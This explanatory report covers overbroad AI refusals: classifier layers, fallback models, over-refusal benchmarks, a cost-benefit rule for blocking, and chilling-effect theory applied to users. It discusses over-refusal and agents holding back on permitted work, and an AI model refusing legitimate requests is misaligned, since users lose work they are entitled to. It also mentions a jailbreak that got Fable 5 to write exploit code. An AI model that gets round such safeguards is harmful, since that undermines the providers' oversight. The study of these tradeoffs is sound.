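# How overbroad AI refusals change what users do and distort legitimate work

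## What overbroad refusals are and why they happen

AI models, and the filters that providers run around them, sometimes refuse harmless or useful requests. This happened on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, opened a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and typed "hello!" An automated filter flagged the session and handed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Famulare wrote in a bug report, quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), that the same thing happened on the first turn of nearly every session, with no code or files loaded.

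A *refusal* occurs when a model declines a request or the provider's system blocks it. A refusal is *overbroad*, or an *over-refusal*, when the request is legitimate and the safeguard's makers either never meant to block it or block it only as a precaution. A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard flags as harmful. Famulare's greeting was a false positive, and flagging it was clearly an error.

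Many overbroad refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Engineers can train a filter to make fewer errors, but a provider can reduce the safety margin only by learning to distinguish requests or users more precisely, or by accepting more risk.

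### Where a request can fail

A refusal can come from any of three places, though they may look the same to the user. The first is a *safety classifier*, a smaller automated system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as risky. It can stop a request before the model has written anything, or cut the answer off partway. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Anthropic's Opus 5. A probe examines the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) on every request, and passes whatever it flags to a second model trained to assess the request and the answer.

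A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still decline in its own words because its developers trained it to decline certain things. If the model does answer, an output filter can still block the answer. Most benchmarks combine all these refusals into a single rate. Jordan (2026) counts the refusals at each layer separately in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*.

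Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to six models. Most of the prompts came from collections built to provoke needless refusals, so the counts don't show how often ordinary users are refused. Opus 5 refused 1,584 of the prompts. Its input classifier stopped about half of these (794) before they reached the model, and the model itself refused the other 790 in writing.

The two layers also tended to stop different kinds of prompts. Of the 794 prompts the classifier blocked, 517 were labelled benign in the test collections, and only about 135 came from the openly harmful sets. Of the model's 790 written refusals, 436 were responses to prompts from the harmful sets. Part of this difference is probably because the classifier concentrates on a few subjects, such as hacking, while the model has to deal with everything.

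Other providers' classifiers fired far less often. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 policy blocks, Google's two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Jordan logged only four output-filter events in nearly 46,000 conversations.

Providers can soften a block with a *fallback*, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the system reruns the blocked request on the weaker model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the same filter again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

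Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different default for companies that build their own products on these models. Unless the developer has configured a fallback, a request blocked at the outset returns a technically successful response with no content. A tag usually identifies the policy area that triggered the block: cyber harm, biological harm, building rival AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, or general harms. Anthropic warns that harmless or beneficial work can trigger four of these five. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, a refusal by the model itself can carry the same stop code. Software therefore has to check the tag to identify which classifier, if any, caused the refusal.

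Users can see refusals and labelled fallbacks. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden intervention aimed at people developing rival frontier models, which made its answers less effective by, for instance, altering the prompt. Claburn gives Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reports that the company promised a day after the launch to make the intervention visible. A test that counts refusals would not detect these degraded answers.

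### How researchers count overbroad refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Röttger and colleagues released an early collection, XSTest, in 2023, and Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench in 2024. XSTest is now of little use for testing leading models. Jordan found written refusals on 0.4% to 2.8% of its prompts, depending on the model, and similarly low rates on two other early suites. Written refusal rates still differ widely between models on the hard portion of OR-Bench (6.2% to 32.8%) and on FalseReject, a 2025 collection (15.2% to 45.2%).

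The ranking of models depends on whether a test counts classifier blocks as well as the refusals models write themselves. On FalseReject, Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote refusals to similar shares of the prompts, 15.7% and 15.2%. But Opus 5's classifier blocked a further 13.0%, bringing its total to 28.7%. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, the classifier accounts for nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals.

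Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are detected. A common shortcut is to search for stock openings such as "I'm sorry". Jordan compared this shortcut with the verdicts of two judge models. It overstated the refusal rate of GPT-5 mini (32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%), because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It understated the rate for Opus 5, which declines in a more conversational tone (7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%).

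For agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, the question is whether to go ahead with an action or hold. On *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the situations where they should have proceeded, and went ahead in 1.0% of those where they should have held. Each rate is calculated separately, so the gap isn't caused by the benchmark having more cases of one kind than the other. But the cases where models should have proceeded may have been harder to recognise, and because the benchmark is full of deliberately tricky cases, its results are little guide to how often these errors happen in everyday use.

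### Rare malice and common mistakes

Overbroad refusals happen largely because malicious requests are rare, so even a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them from people who mean harm, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 9 or 10 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one in a thousand blocked requests is malicious.

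Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, a small error rate across the large harmless majority produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Even if the provider cuts its wrong flags by 85%, the classifier still blocks about 1,500 harmless requests, or some 160 for every malicious one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. That figure counts both warranted and unwarranted fallbacks, so it does not give the change in the false positive rate.

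Actual false positive rates are hard to find. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and according to Claburn it did not immediately respond when asked to quantify the refusals. Its billing rules provide indirect evidence. To discourage people from probing the filters at scale, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories were biology, rival model development and reasoning extraction. The absence of cyber suggests that false positives remained more common there.

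### When blocking is worth it

Whether 10,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on the stakes on each side, which we can compare using expected values. For a single request, let *p* be the probability that the sender is malicious. Let *q* be the share of malicious senders who have no equal substitute for the answer, such as another model or a textbook, and let *H* be the average harm that follows when one of them gets it. The expected harm of answering is then *p·q·H*.

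Now let *B* be the benefit of answering a harmless request. Blocking throws that benefit away whenever the sender is harmless, an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*B*. So blocking is the better choice when

*p·q·H* > (1 − *p*)·*B*.

Dividing both sides by *p·B* makes the rule easier to use. Blocking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of harmless requests per malicious one, is smaller than *q·H/B*, the number of harmless requests worth blocking to stop one malicious one.

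In the example above, the classifier flags about 1,050 harmless requests for each malicious one it catches, and lets through about two million harmless requests for each malicious one it misses. Suppose *H* is ten million times *B*. That ratio is not extreme. If a harmless answer is worth one dollar, it puts the harm at ten million dollars, far less than the cost of a pandemic. What the provider should do then depends on *q*.

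| Malicious users with no equal substitute (*q*) | Harmless requests worth blocking to stop one malicious one | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000,000 | Block everything, flagged or not |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Block what the classifier flags, answer the rest |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Answer even the flagged requests |

When *H* is very large, a provider can rationally accept thousands of false positives for each true positive. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic (a high *H*) and that the model could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else (a high *q*).

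A small *q* weakens the case for blocking, since blocking someone who can get the same help elsewhere prevents nothing. A more precise classifier can partly restore that case. In the table's last row, cutting wrong flags by 85% would leave about 160 harmless requests flagged for each malicious one. Blocking is worthwhile up to 1,000, so it would make sense again.

The first row is worrying because the rule leads to blocking everybody if *H* is large enough, and anyone can reach that result by imagining a worse disaster. *H* therefore has to be a realistic average over malicious users, most of whom would presumably fail even with the answer. People who disagree about how broad safeguards should be are often disagreeing about this average or about *q*, both of which are hard to measure.

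The clearest evidence on *q* comes from an episode in June 2026. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code, so *q* was close to zero for this task.

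Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and conceded that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Judged on that task alone, this is a bad trade. Anthropic's own proposal for grading *jailbreaks*, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, follows the same logic as *q*, giving a low score for capability gain when existing tools can already do the same thing.

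There is still a reasonable case for the wide margin, because attackers adapt. Anthropic points out that most jailbreaks are narrow. A user who gets slightly past the filter therefore reaches the requests in the margin, which are unlikely to hurt anyone, rather than the dangerous ones. The chance of malice, *p*, also changes in response to the filter. Skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so *p* may rise in a category once the provider opens it to everyone.

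The value of *q* can also be low for each question but high for the project as a whole. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters meant to prevent extended, end-to-end work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each step in such a project might be in some textbook, but patient guidance through all of them is not.

A provider also weighs its own interests. The export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users for nearly three weeks because it could not check nationality in real time. After that, a company may well count the risk of another shutdown as a harm when deciding what to refuse, regardless of the danger to the public.

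If a weaker fallback model answers the blocked request nearly as well, the user loses only the difference, so *B* shrinks and the rule favours wider blocking. That may be part of why Anthropic was willing to set its margins so wide. The loss then falls mainly on people whose work needs the stronger model. *B*, as defined here, also covers only the missing answer, so it understates the harm of a wrong block if users stop asking altogether or take their work to a tool with weaker safeguards.

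### Why harmless wording sets off safeguards

A safeguard cannot detect a user's intentions from the text of a request and perhaps some information about the account. It must rely on features that harmful requests tend to share, but that many harmless requests also have.

Some of these features have nothing to do with the subject of the request. In its guidance on the Sonnet 4.5 filters, which target weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic warns developers that the filters can fire on Base64 strings (data written as letters and digits) and git commit hashes (the identifiers that version-control software assigns to each change). This happens because encoded text resembles the ciphers people use to get forbidden requests past a filter. Long instructions with complicated conditions can also trigger the filters.

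Words that name a request's subject are a more obvious cause of overbroad refusals. Claburn collected complaints from Fable 5's first days. An immunologist reported that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect.

A block may also be triggered by text the user never typed. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. This may explain the blocked "hello!". Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Famulare saw the filter fire on a bare greeting in six consecutive sessions and concluded that it was scoring the fixed material Claude Code sends before every message, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions. This is one user's inference from the outside, but it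 fits the facts better than the idea that the greeting itself triggered the filter. The same cause might explain a complaint on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Claude opus 4.7*, whose writer was repeatedly blocked on edits as small as switching a setting from true to false. If so, rewording the message would not have helped.

The model's own refusals are also sensitive to surface wording, and interpretability research suggests why. In earlier work that Jordan reviews, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, which the text of a request can strengthen or weaken. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode this direction separately from their assessment of whether a request is harmful. A model can therefore encode a request as harmless and still refuse it if the wording activates the refusal direction strongly enough. Other researchers have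 shown that rephrasing a request without changing its content can change whether the model refuses.

### Who meets refusals more often

If surface features matter this much, a mention of race, religion or gender might matter too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *persona prompts*, which tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person. The study combined 15 personas with nine prompt wordings and gave 16 open-weight models (those with public parameters) three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is.

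Averaged over the models, the Black persona had the highest false refusal rate, at 14.67%, followed by the white persona at 12.34%. The rates for the transgender and Muslim personas were a little over 8%, and those for the able-bodied, male, atheist and female personas were between 4% and 5%. The models may be treating any mention of race, next to a request to rate offensive language, as a sign of harmful content to come. This explanation is likelier than a simple bias against minorities, which is hard to reconcile with the white persona's high rate.

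The choice of model and task made a much larger difference. False refusals averaged 1.37% on the logic task and 14.68% on the offensiveness task. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the time, while the later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.10%. Newer versions mostly refused less in the Llama and Qwen families, but the second generation of Google's Gemma refused more than the first. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research had overestimated the effect of personas, though they do not dismiss it. Adding a persona raised refusals on the offensiveness task by about 13 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and by about 17 for Qwen1.5-32B, which hardly refused without one.

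These results are weaker evidence about real users than they seem. The study assigned an identity to the model, whereas a user who mentions being Muslim is describing themselves. Some of the refusals it counted, such as "I am an AI and have no personal opinions", were objections to the role-play. It also detected refusals by their opening phrases, a shortcut that gave wrong results for GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 in Jordan's comparison. All 16 models are small or medium-sized and now old, and none ran behind a provider's classifier.

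On current hosted models, which a provider runs and can filter, a user's account may come to affect refusals more than any identity the user states. Anthropic says it is adding a range of "account trust signals" to the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 so that they block fewer legitimate requests. The same request could then be blocked for one user and allowed for another.

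## What the theory of chilling effects predicts

When an AI model wrongly refuses a question, the user loses one answer. The user loses more if they then stop asking similar questions, including ones the model would have answered. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*, in which people refrain from lawful or permitted activity because they fear the consequences or are unsure of them. The idea developed in US free-speech law, where judges used it to strike down statutes. Privacy scholars and social scientists have since explained the same behaviour in other ways, and their explanations lead to different predictions about what users do after a refusal.

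### How chilling became a legal doctrine

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) traces the term "chilling effect" to a 1951 article by Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court adopted it over the next fifteen years, often in cases about anti-communist laws and the civil rights movement. In 1958, for example, the Court barred Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because disclosure would discourage people from associating with the group.

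The best-known statement of the idea is in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement that criticised the handling of civil rights demonstrations in Montgomery, Alabama, and contained minor factual errors. A jury awarded the city's police commissioner $500,000 for libel. Alabama accepted truth as a defence, but Justice William Brennan thought this gave critics too little protection. He argued that people who are right about an official may still keep quiet because they doubt they can prove it in court or fear the expense. They "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. The Court therefore ruled that a public official can win such a case only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

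The same worry motivates the *overbreadth* doctrine, which lets a court strike down a whole statute if it forbids a lot of lawful speech relative to its legitimate uses. Even someone the state could properly punish may bring the challenge, on behalf of everyone the law has deterred from speaking. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) notes that no other area of constitutional law has a rule like it. A court would surely strike down a speech law that caught a thousand lawful statements for every unlawful one, the ratio in the earlier filter example.

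In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, Justice Elena Kagan listed three reasons a lawful speaker might hold back. The speaker may not know which side of the line a statement falls on, may worry that the legal system will get it wrong, or may fear the cost of a legal case. The Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker was at least reckless about how the words would come across. Kagan conceded that this would protect some real threats, but accepted that to avoid deterring lawful speech.

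### Schauer's argument from error

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave these cases a common theory, which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. A person who knows that a statement is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise, so the lawful statement carries an expected punishment. If a newspaper thinks it has a 2% chance of wrongly losing a $500,000 libel suit, printing a true story has an expected cost of $10,000 before legal fees. The newspaper drops stories that are worth less to it than that. This would not happen if everyone understood the law perfectly and no court ever misapplied it. Schauer regarded the subject as a branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty.

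No legal system can avoid all errors, so lawmakers have to choose which kind they would rather make. Schauer argued that wrongly silencing lawful speech does more harm than wrongly permitting speech the law could have punished, and that legal rules should therefore lean towards permitting speech. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though this lets some guilty people go free.

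One reason for the preference, which Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky emphasize, is that speech benefits people other than the speaker. The newspaper in the example weighs its own profit against its own risk and leaves out what its readers would have learned, so it may drop a story that was worth printing for society as a whole. The same can happen with a question for an AI model when the answer would have benefited a researcher's patients or a programmer's customers.

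### Being watched, and following the norm

Schauer's theory depends on the threat of a penalty, but people also hold back without one. Penney found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that US intelligence agencies were conducting mass surveillance, although reading the articles was legal.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove had already widened the theory to cover such cases. He argued that people who know someone is collecting information about them fear consequences such as embarrassing disclosures, identity theft or being put on a watch list. Like pollution, widespread surveillance also affects society as a whole, by making everyone more cautious about unpopular opinions and activities. Neil Richards, another privacy scholar, added the idea of *intellectual privacy*, the freedom to read and think without being watched. This idea fits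 AI models better than the speech cases do, since most people who ask a model a question want to find something out rather than address the public.

Penney thinks both accounts assume people calculate more than they do. Psychology experiments show that people often don't weigh costs and benefits the way deterrence theory requires, and most people know little about the law that is supposed to deter them. Research on criminal punishment finds that its deterrent effects are often small. People also seem to change their behaviour when they have no harm to fear, legal or otherwise. In "watching eye" experiments, participants behaved more honestly or cooperatively near a picture of eyes. The evidence from these experiments is shaky, however. Penney acknowledges that some meta-analyses found no effect on generosity, though others support an effect on antisocial behaviour.

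Penney attributes chilling effects to conformity rather than fear. People who are unsure what is allowed follow the local norm and do what others presumably would. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, gives the example of a crowded bus stop, where passengers form a line although no law requires it, and anyone who pushes in risks a scolding. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's 2025 book *Chilling Effects*, lists four things that make people more likely to conform: observation, uncertainty, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is behind them. The chilling effect is stronger when several of these are present.

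Penney's theory also changes what an observer should look for. Schauer was concerned with people staying silent, while Penney expects them to keep speaking but say blander, more acceptable things. After a refusal, a user might keep using the model every day but gradually stop asking it about anything awkward.

The theory's own weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result. Penney accepts that people who conform will go quiet in a group that prizes caution and become more extreme in one that prizes outrage. To test the theory, a researcher would have to establish what people think the norm is before looking at what they do. Penney also accepts that deterrence plays a role where enforcement targets individuals, so the two theories overlap in those cases. Chen mainly criticizes the book for drawing heavily on US examples when the phenomenon crosses borders.

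### Doubts about the evidence

Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), accepts that chilling probably happens but argues that judges can't measure it well enough to build rules on it. A court must guess what people would have said under a different law, and then how much more they would say under each possible remedy. Kendrick reviews the available studies, including litigation data, surveys and economic models, and concludes that they can't justify choosing one legal standard over another. A court might be right that strict libel law silences people and still not know whether requiring proof of recklessness, rather than carelessness, would fix the problem.

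This criticism also applies to AI refusals. A provider might reasonably suspect that its filter discourages biologists, but it cannot determine from that suspicion whether to narrow the filter by a tenth or by half.

Suneal Bedi went further and called the chilling effect a myth. In a study he discusses in ThinkND's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*, he used text analysis of people's messages to test whether restrictions on social media posts discourage more speech than they forbid. The restrictions had little or no effect on the messages' content and at most slightly changed their style and tone.

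Field experiments on Twitter support the same conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) summarises work in which a researcher reported randomly selected hateful posts, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote those posts did not become less active or less likely to post hate again.

Both results are good evidence against the idea that any restriction will silence people, but weaker evidence about cautious users with legitimate questions. Text analysis misses the people who decided not to write. The change of tone that Bedi treats as minor also closely resembles what Penney's theory predicts. The Twitter experiment studied people who post hateful messages in public, who have already shown that they are hard to embarrass. A nurse who worries that a question about overdoses will look suspicious may be easier to deter.

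The Supreme Court has also doubted claims based on chilling effects. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists objected to the US Army's spying on lawful protest groups. The Court held that a "subjective" chill did not entitle them to sue and that they had to show a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one. It applied the same rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) to lawyers and journalists who had changed how they communicated for fear of interception. They could not prove that the government had listened to them, and the government does not notify people when it listens.

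*Laird* is a ruling about who may bring a case, and it leaves open whether the activists were holding back. The Court has not required the same proof in every case. In 2011 it struck down an Arizona election-funding law for discouraging campaign spending and excused the thin evidence, saying "it is never easy to prove a negative". Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky conclude that the justices accept claims of chilling when they like the result and otherwise reject them as speculative.

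The rule in *Laird* also has a selection problem. *Chilling Effect* (Askin, 2009) mentions the argument that the people who sued could hardly be chilled, since they had been willing to identify themselves publicly by filing suit. By that reasoning, only people who never come forward could prove a chill. Judging AI refusals by the complaints users post online has a similar problem, because those complaints leave out users who stay silent.

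The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* recalls that Schauer himself thought in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions behind the doctrine were "most likely unprovable". It replies to sceptics that Snowden's disclosures let researchers compare behaviour before and after a sudden change in what the public knew. That answers the charge that chilling can't be measured at all. Kendrick's point about remedies still holds, because a court or a provider cannot tell from a fall in page views which rule would restore them.

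### What carries over to a private provider

The legal doctrine does not apply to AI refusals. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as one that begins with government action, and a company that filters its own product is not the government. A user whom Anthropic's classifier blocks by mistake therefore has no overbreadth claim. But Schauer's reasoning about behaviour doesn't depend on who makes the mistake, so a rational person will allow for a provider's errors just as they would for a court's.

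The stakes are usually much lower for AI users, though. A newspaper has to risk a lawsuit to find out where the legal line is, while a user can just type the question. If the model refuses, the user loses a minute and perhaps a small fee, since Anthropic bills developers for some blocked requests. Such easy testing removes much of the uncertainty that Schauer's theory depends on, but not all of it, because the result may not hold for the next request. Providers retrain their classifiers, and a file or search result that the user never read can trigger a block.

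Users sometimes risk more than a refusal. Providers keep logs of conversations and suspend accounts that break their rules. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a case to the police when its human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Few legitimate users will ever face such a referral, but many can't be sure how a log will look to someone else. In Penney's survey *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, respondents considered several hypothetical situations and expected to hold back most after receiving a personal legal notice or when the government was watching. People's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence, but these suggest that a warning attached to someone's account would discourage more than a general policy on a website.

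Fear of the government may also affect users through the provider. Penney cites work in law and economics which predicts that people facing unpredictable liability will do more to comply than the law requires. The stricter coding filter that Anthropic trained after the export controls on Fable 5 may be an example. If so, Anthropic went further than the law required, and its users got refusals as a result.

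Developers also reverse Schauer's preference between errors where misuse could be catastrophic, as Anthropic did with biology questions at Fable 5's launch. This is compatible with Schauer's method, if not his conclusion, because the preference depends on how large the harms are. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, a far greater harm than the ruined reputation a libel can cause. Schauer later took up the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the danger. In *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, he observed that most free-speech disputes are about whether the speech actually causes the harm. For an AI model, the equivalent dispute is about *q* in the provider's rule, the share of malicious users who could not get the same help elsewhere.

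Permitting too much can also silence people. Penney criticizes the Court in *Counterman* for ignoring the musician who received the messages. She cancelled concerts and eventually gave up her singing career. Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025; abstract on LexBlog) argues more generally that people who fear for their physical safety speak less and speak differently. The Twitter experiment supports this, since the targets of hateful posts became more active after the researcher reported the posts. A model that helped people write harassment could silence the people harassed, which is the same kind of damage an overbroad filter can do to its users.

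### When it is worth asking

A simple model of the user's choice brings these considerations together. Let *p* be the user's own estimate of the chance of getting an answer (not the chance of malice, which is what *p* meant in the provider's rule). Let *V* be the value of the answer and *c* the cost of a refused try. Let *s* be the chance of a sanction, such as a suspended account, and *L* the loss it would cause. Finally, let *u* be the value of the best alternative, which might be another model, a search engine, a colleague or nothing at all. The user asks if

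*p·V* − (1 − *p*)·*c* − *s·L* > *u*.

Suppose that *V* = 10, *c* = 1, *s* = 0.01, *L* = 200 and *u* = 4. If a user expects an answer nine times out of ten (*p* = 0.9), asking is worth 9 − 0.1 − 2 = 6.9, more than the alternative's 4. At *p* = 0.6, asking is worth only 6 − 0.4 − 2 = 3.6, so the user goes elsewhere. Without the risk of a sanction, it would be worth 5.6, and the user would ask.

Solving the inequality for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which asking is worthwhile:

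*p* > (*u* + *c* + *s·L*) / (*V* + *c*).

With these numbers, the threshold is 7/11 (about 64%), or 5/11 (about 45%) without the sanction. The table shows how small changes lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | Value of asking | Best alternative | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an answer 60% of the time | 3.6 | 4 | Uses the alternative |
| Rewording raises the chance to 90%, for 1 unit of effort | 5.9 | 4 | Rewords |
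| Asks a milder question (*V* = 7, *p* = 0.95, no sanction risk) | 6.6 | 4 | Settles for less |
| Expects an answer 90% of the time, but a rival model is worth 7 | 6.9 | 7 | Switches |
| Expects an answer 20% of the time and has no alternative | −0.8 | 0 | Gives up |

Giving up altogether is the hardest outcome to produce. Without a sanction, the user in the last row would value asking at 1.2 and would still try, even though they expect a refusal four times out of five. If a refusal wastes only a minute, a rational user with no alternative should give up only when the chance of an answer is below 1 in 11. So if many people stop asking after one or two refusals, they probably fear something worse than a refusal, badly underestimate their chances, or aren't calculating at all. The last explanation would support Penney's account.

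The true risk of suspension for ordinary questions can't be 1% per request, because most regular users would then be suspended within a few months. At a more realistic 1 in 10,000, the same loss of 200 would subtract only 0.02, too little to change what the user does. Sanctions matter in this model when users greatly overestimate the risk or when the loss is enormous, as it might be for someone whose job depends on the account. Rewording can also raise the risk, because repeated attempts may look like an effort to get around the filter. If *s* rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the value of rewording falls from 5.9 to 1.9, and the user is better off leaving.

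Users learn *p* from experience, so a chill can outlast its cause. For example, a user might estimate *p* as the share of their questions that have been answered, which is nine out of ten so far. Five refusals in a row lower that share to 9 out of 15, or 60%, which is below the threshold, so the user stops asking. Without the sanction, it would take ten refusals. Once the user stops, no new experience corrects the estimate, so they would not notice if the provider fixed its classifier.

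The model also suggests that a curious student with a small *V* will give up long before a specialist with a deadline. A determined attacker may value the answer more than either, and would then keep trying unless the expected sanction is also much larger. A filter that discourages mainly the mildly interested could therefore leave the provider with a higher proportion of malicious requests.

Penney would object that nobody makes these calculations. The third row of the table, in which the user asks for something tamer and gets it, still fits the conformity theory, because someone following a norm will make the same request without thinking about odds. The provider then records a satisfied user and no refusal, although the user wanted to ask something else. A falling refusal rate can therefore mean either that the filter has improved or that users have learned what not to ask.

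Questions that users never ask can also change whether the provider should block a request. In the earlier example, the more precise classifier blocked about 160 harmless requests for each malicious one, well under the limit of 1,000. If each wrong block also deters users from asking six more harmless questions of equal value, the loss rises to 160 × 7 = 1,120, and the provider should answer instead. This assumes that the six questions go entirely unanswered. If users take them to another model that answers them nearly as well, most of the loss disappears.

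## What earlier surveillance and blocking did to behaviour

Questions that users never send are hard to count. The closest evidence comes from *natural experiments*, sudden changes in people's circumstances that let researchers compare behaviour before and after. Examples include the Snowden leaks and government actions that cut off access to ChatGPT and Instagram, required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and imposed strict security rules on microbiologists.

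### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden leaks

On June 6, 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. In *Chilling Effects*, the Wikipedia study mentioned earlier, Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 English-language articles on terrorism. Penney chose articles that matched terms such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" on a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

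The design is an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

*views* = *a* + *b·t* + *j·D* + *k·s*

Here *t* counts months from the start of the data, *D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and *s* counts months since June 2013. *b* is the original monthly trend, *j* is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and *k* is the change in trend after it. Penney also controlled for total traffic to English Wikipedia, so that a general decline in the site's use would not look like a chilling effect.

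People quote the result both as a fall of about 20% and as a fall of nearly 30%. Both come from the same data.

| Comparison | Fall in views |
|---|---|
| Average month before and after June 2013, all 48 articles | 19% |
| Sudden drop between the fitted lines, all 48 articles | 29% |
| Sudden drop without the article on Hamas | 18% |
| Sudden drop for the 31 most sensitive articles, also without Hamas | 27% |

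Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the announcement from Penney's research group, publicised the "nearly 30 percent" figure. That figure depends heavily on the Hamas article, which had about 72,000 views in most months but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during fighting in Gaza. The 2012 spike lifts the line fitted to the months before the leaks. The 2014 spike comes near the end of the data and tilts the later line upwards, so it starts lower. Both spikes widen the gap between the lines in June 2013 for reasons unrelated to surveillance, so the 18% estimate is safer.

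The same article also affects whether the chill seems to last. Penney found no significant change in the trend with the article included, but without it, monthly views went from growing by about 30,000 a month to shrinking by about 33,000. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the 2014 spike shows that a year after the leaks, huge numbers of people following the news read about a group that the US government lists as terrorist. Either their curiosity outweighed their caution, or the war brought in readers who had never worried about surveillance.

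The main objection to the method is that it has no true control group, since the leaks could affect any reader. As a substitute, Penney used 25 articles about security agencies and related bodies, such as the Department of Homeland Security. Views of these articles fell by only about 1,100 in June 2013, which could easily be chance. This makes a general loss of interest in security an unlikely explanation, but interest in terrorism may have faded after the Boston Marathon bombings of April 15, 2013. If readers looked up terrorism in April and May and lost interest by June, the regression would show much the same drop.

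Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of a chilling effect because it was higher than the workers' ratings on the other questions, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

### What people typed into Google

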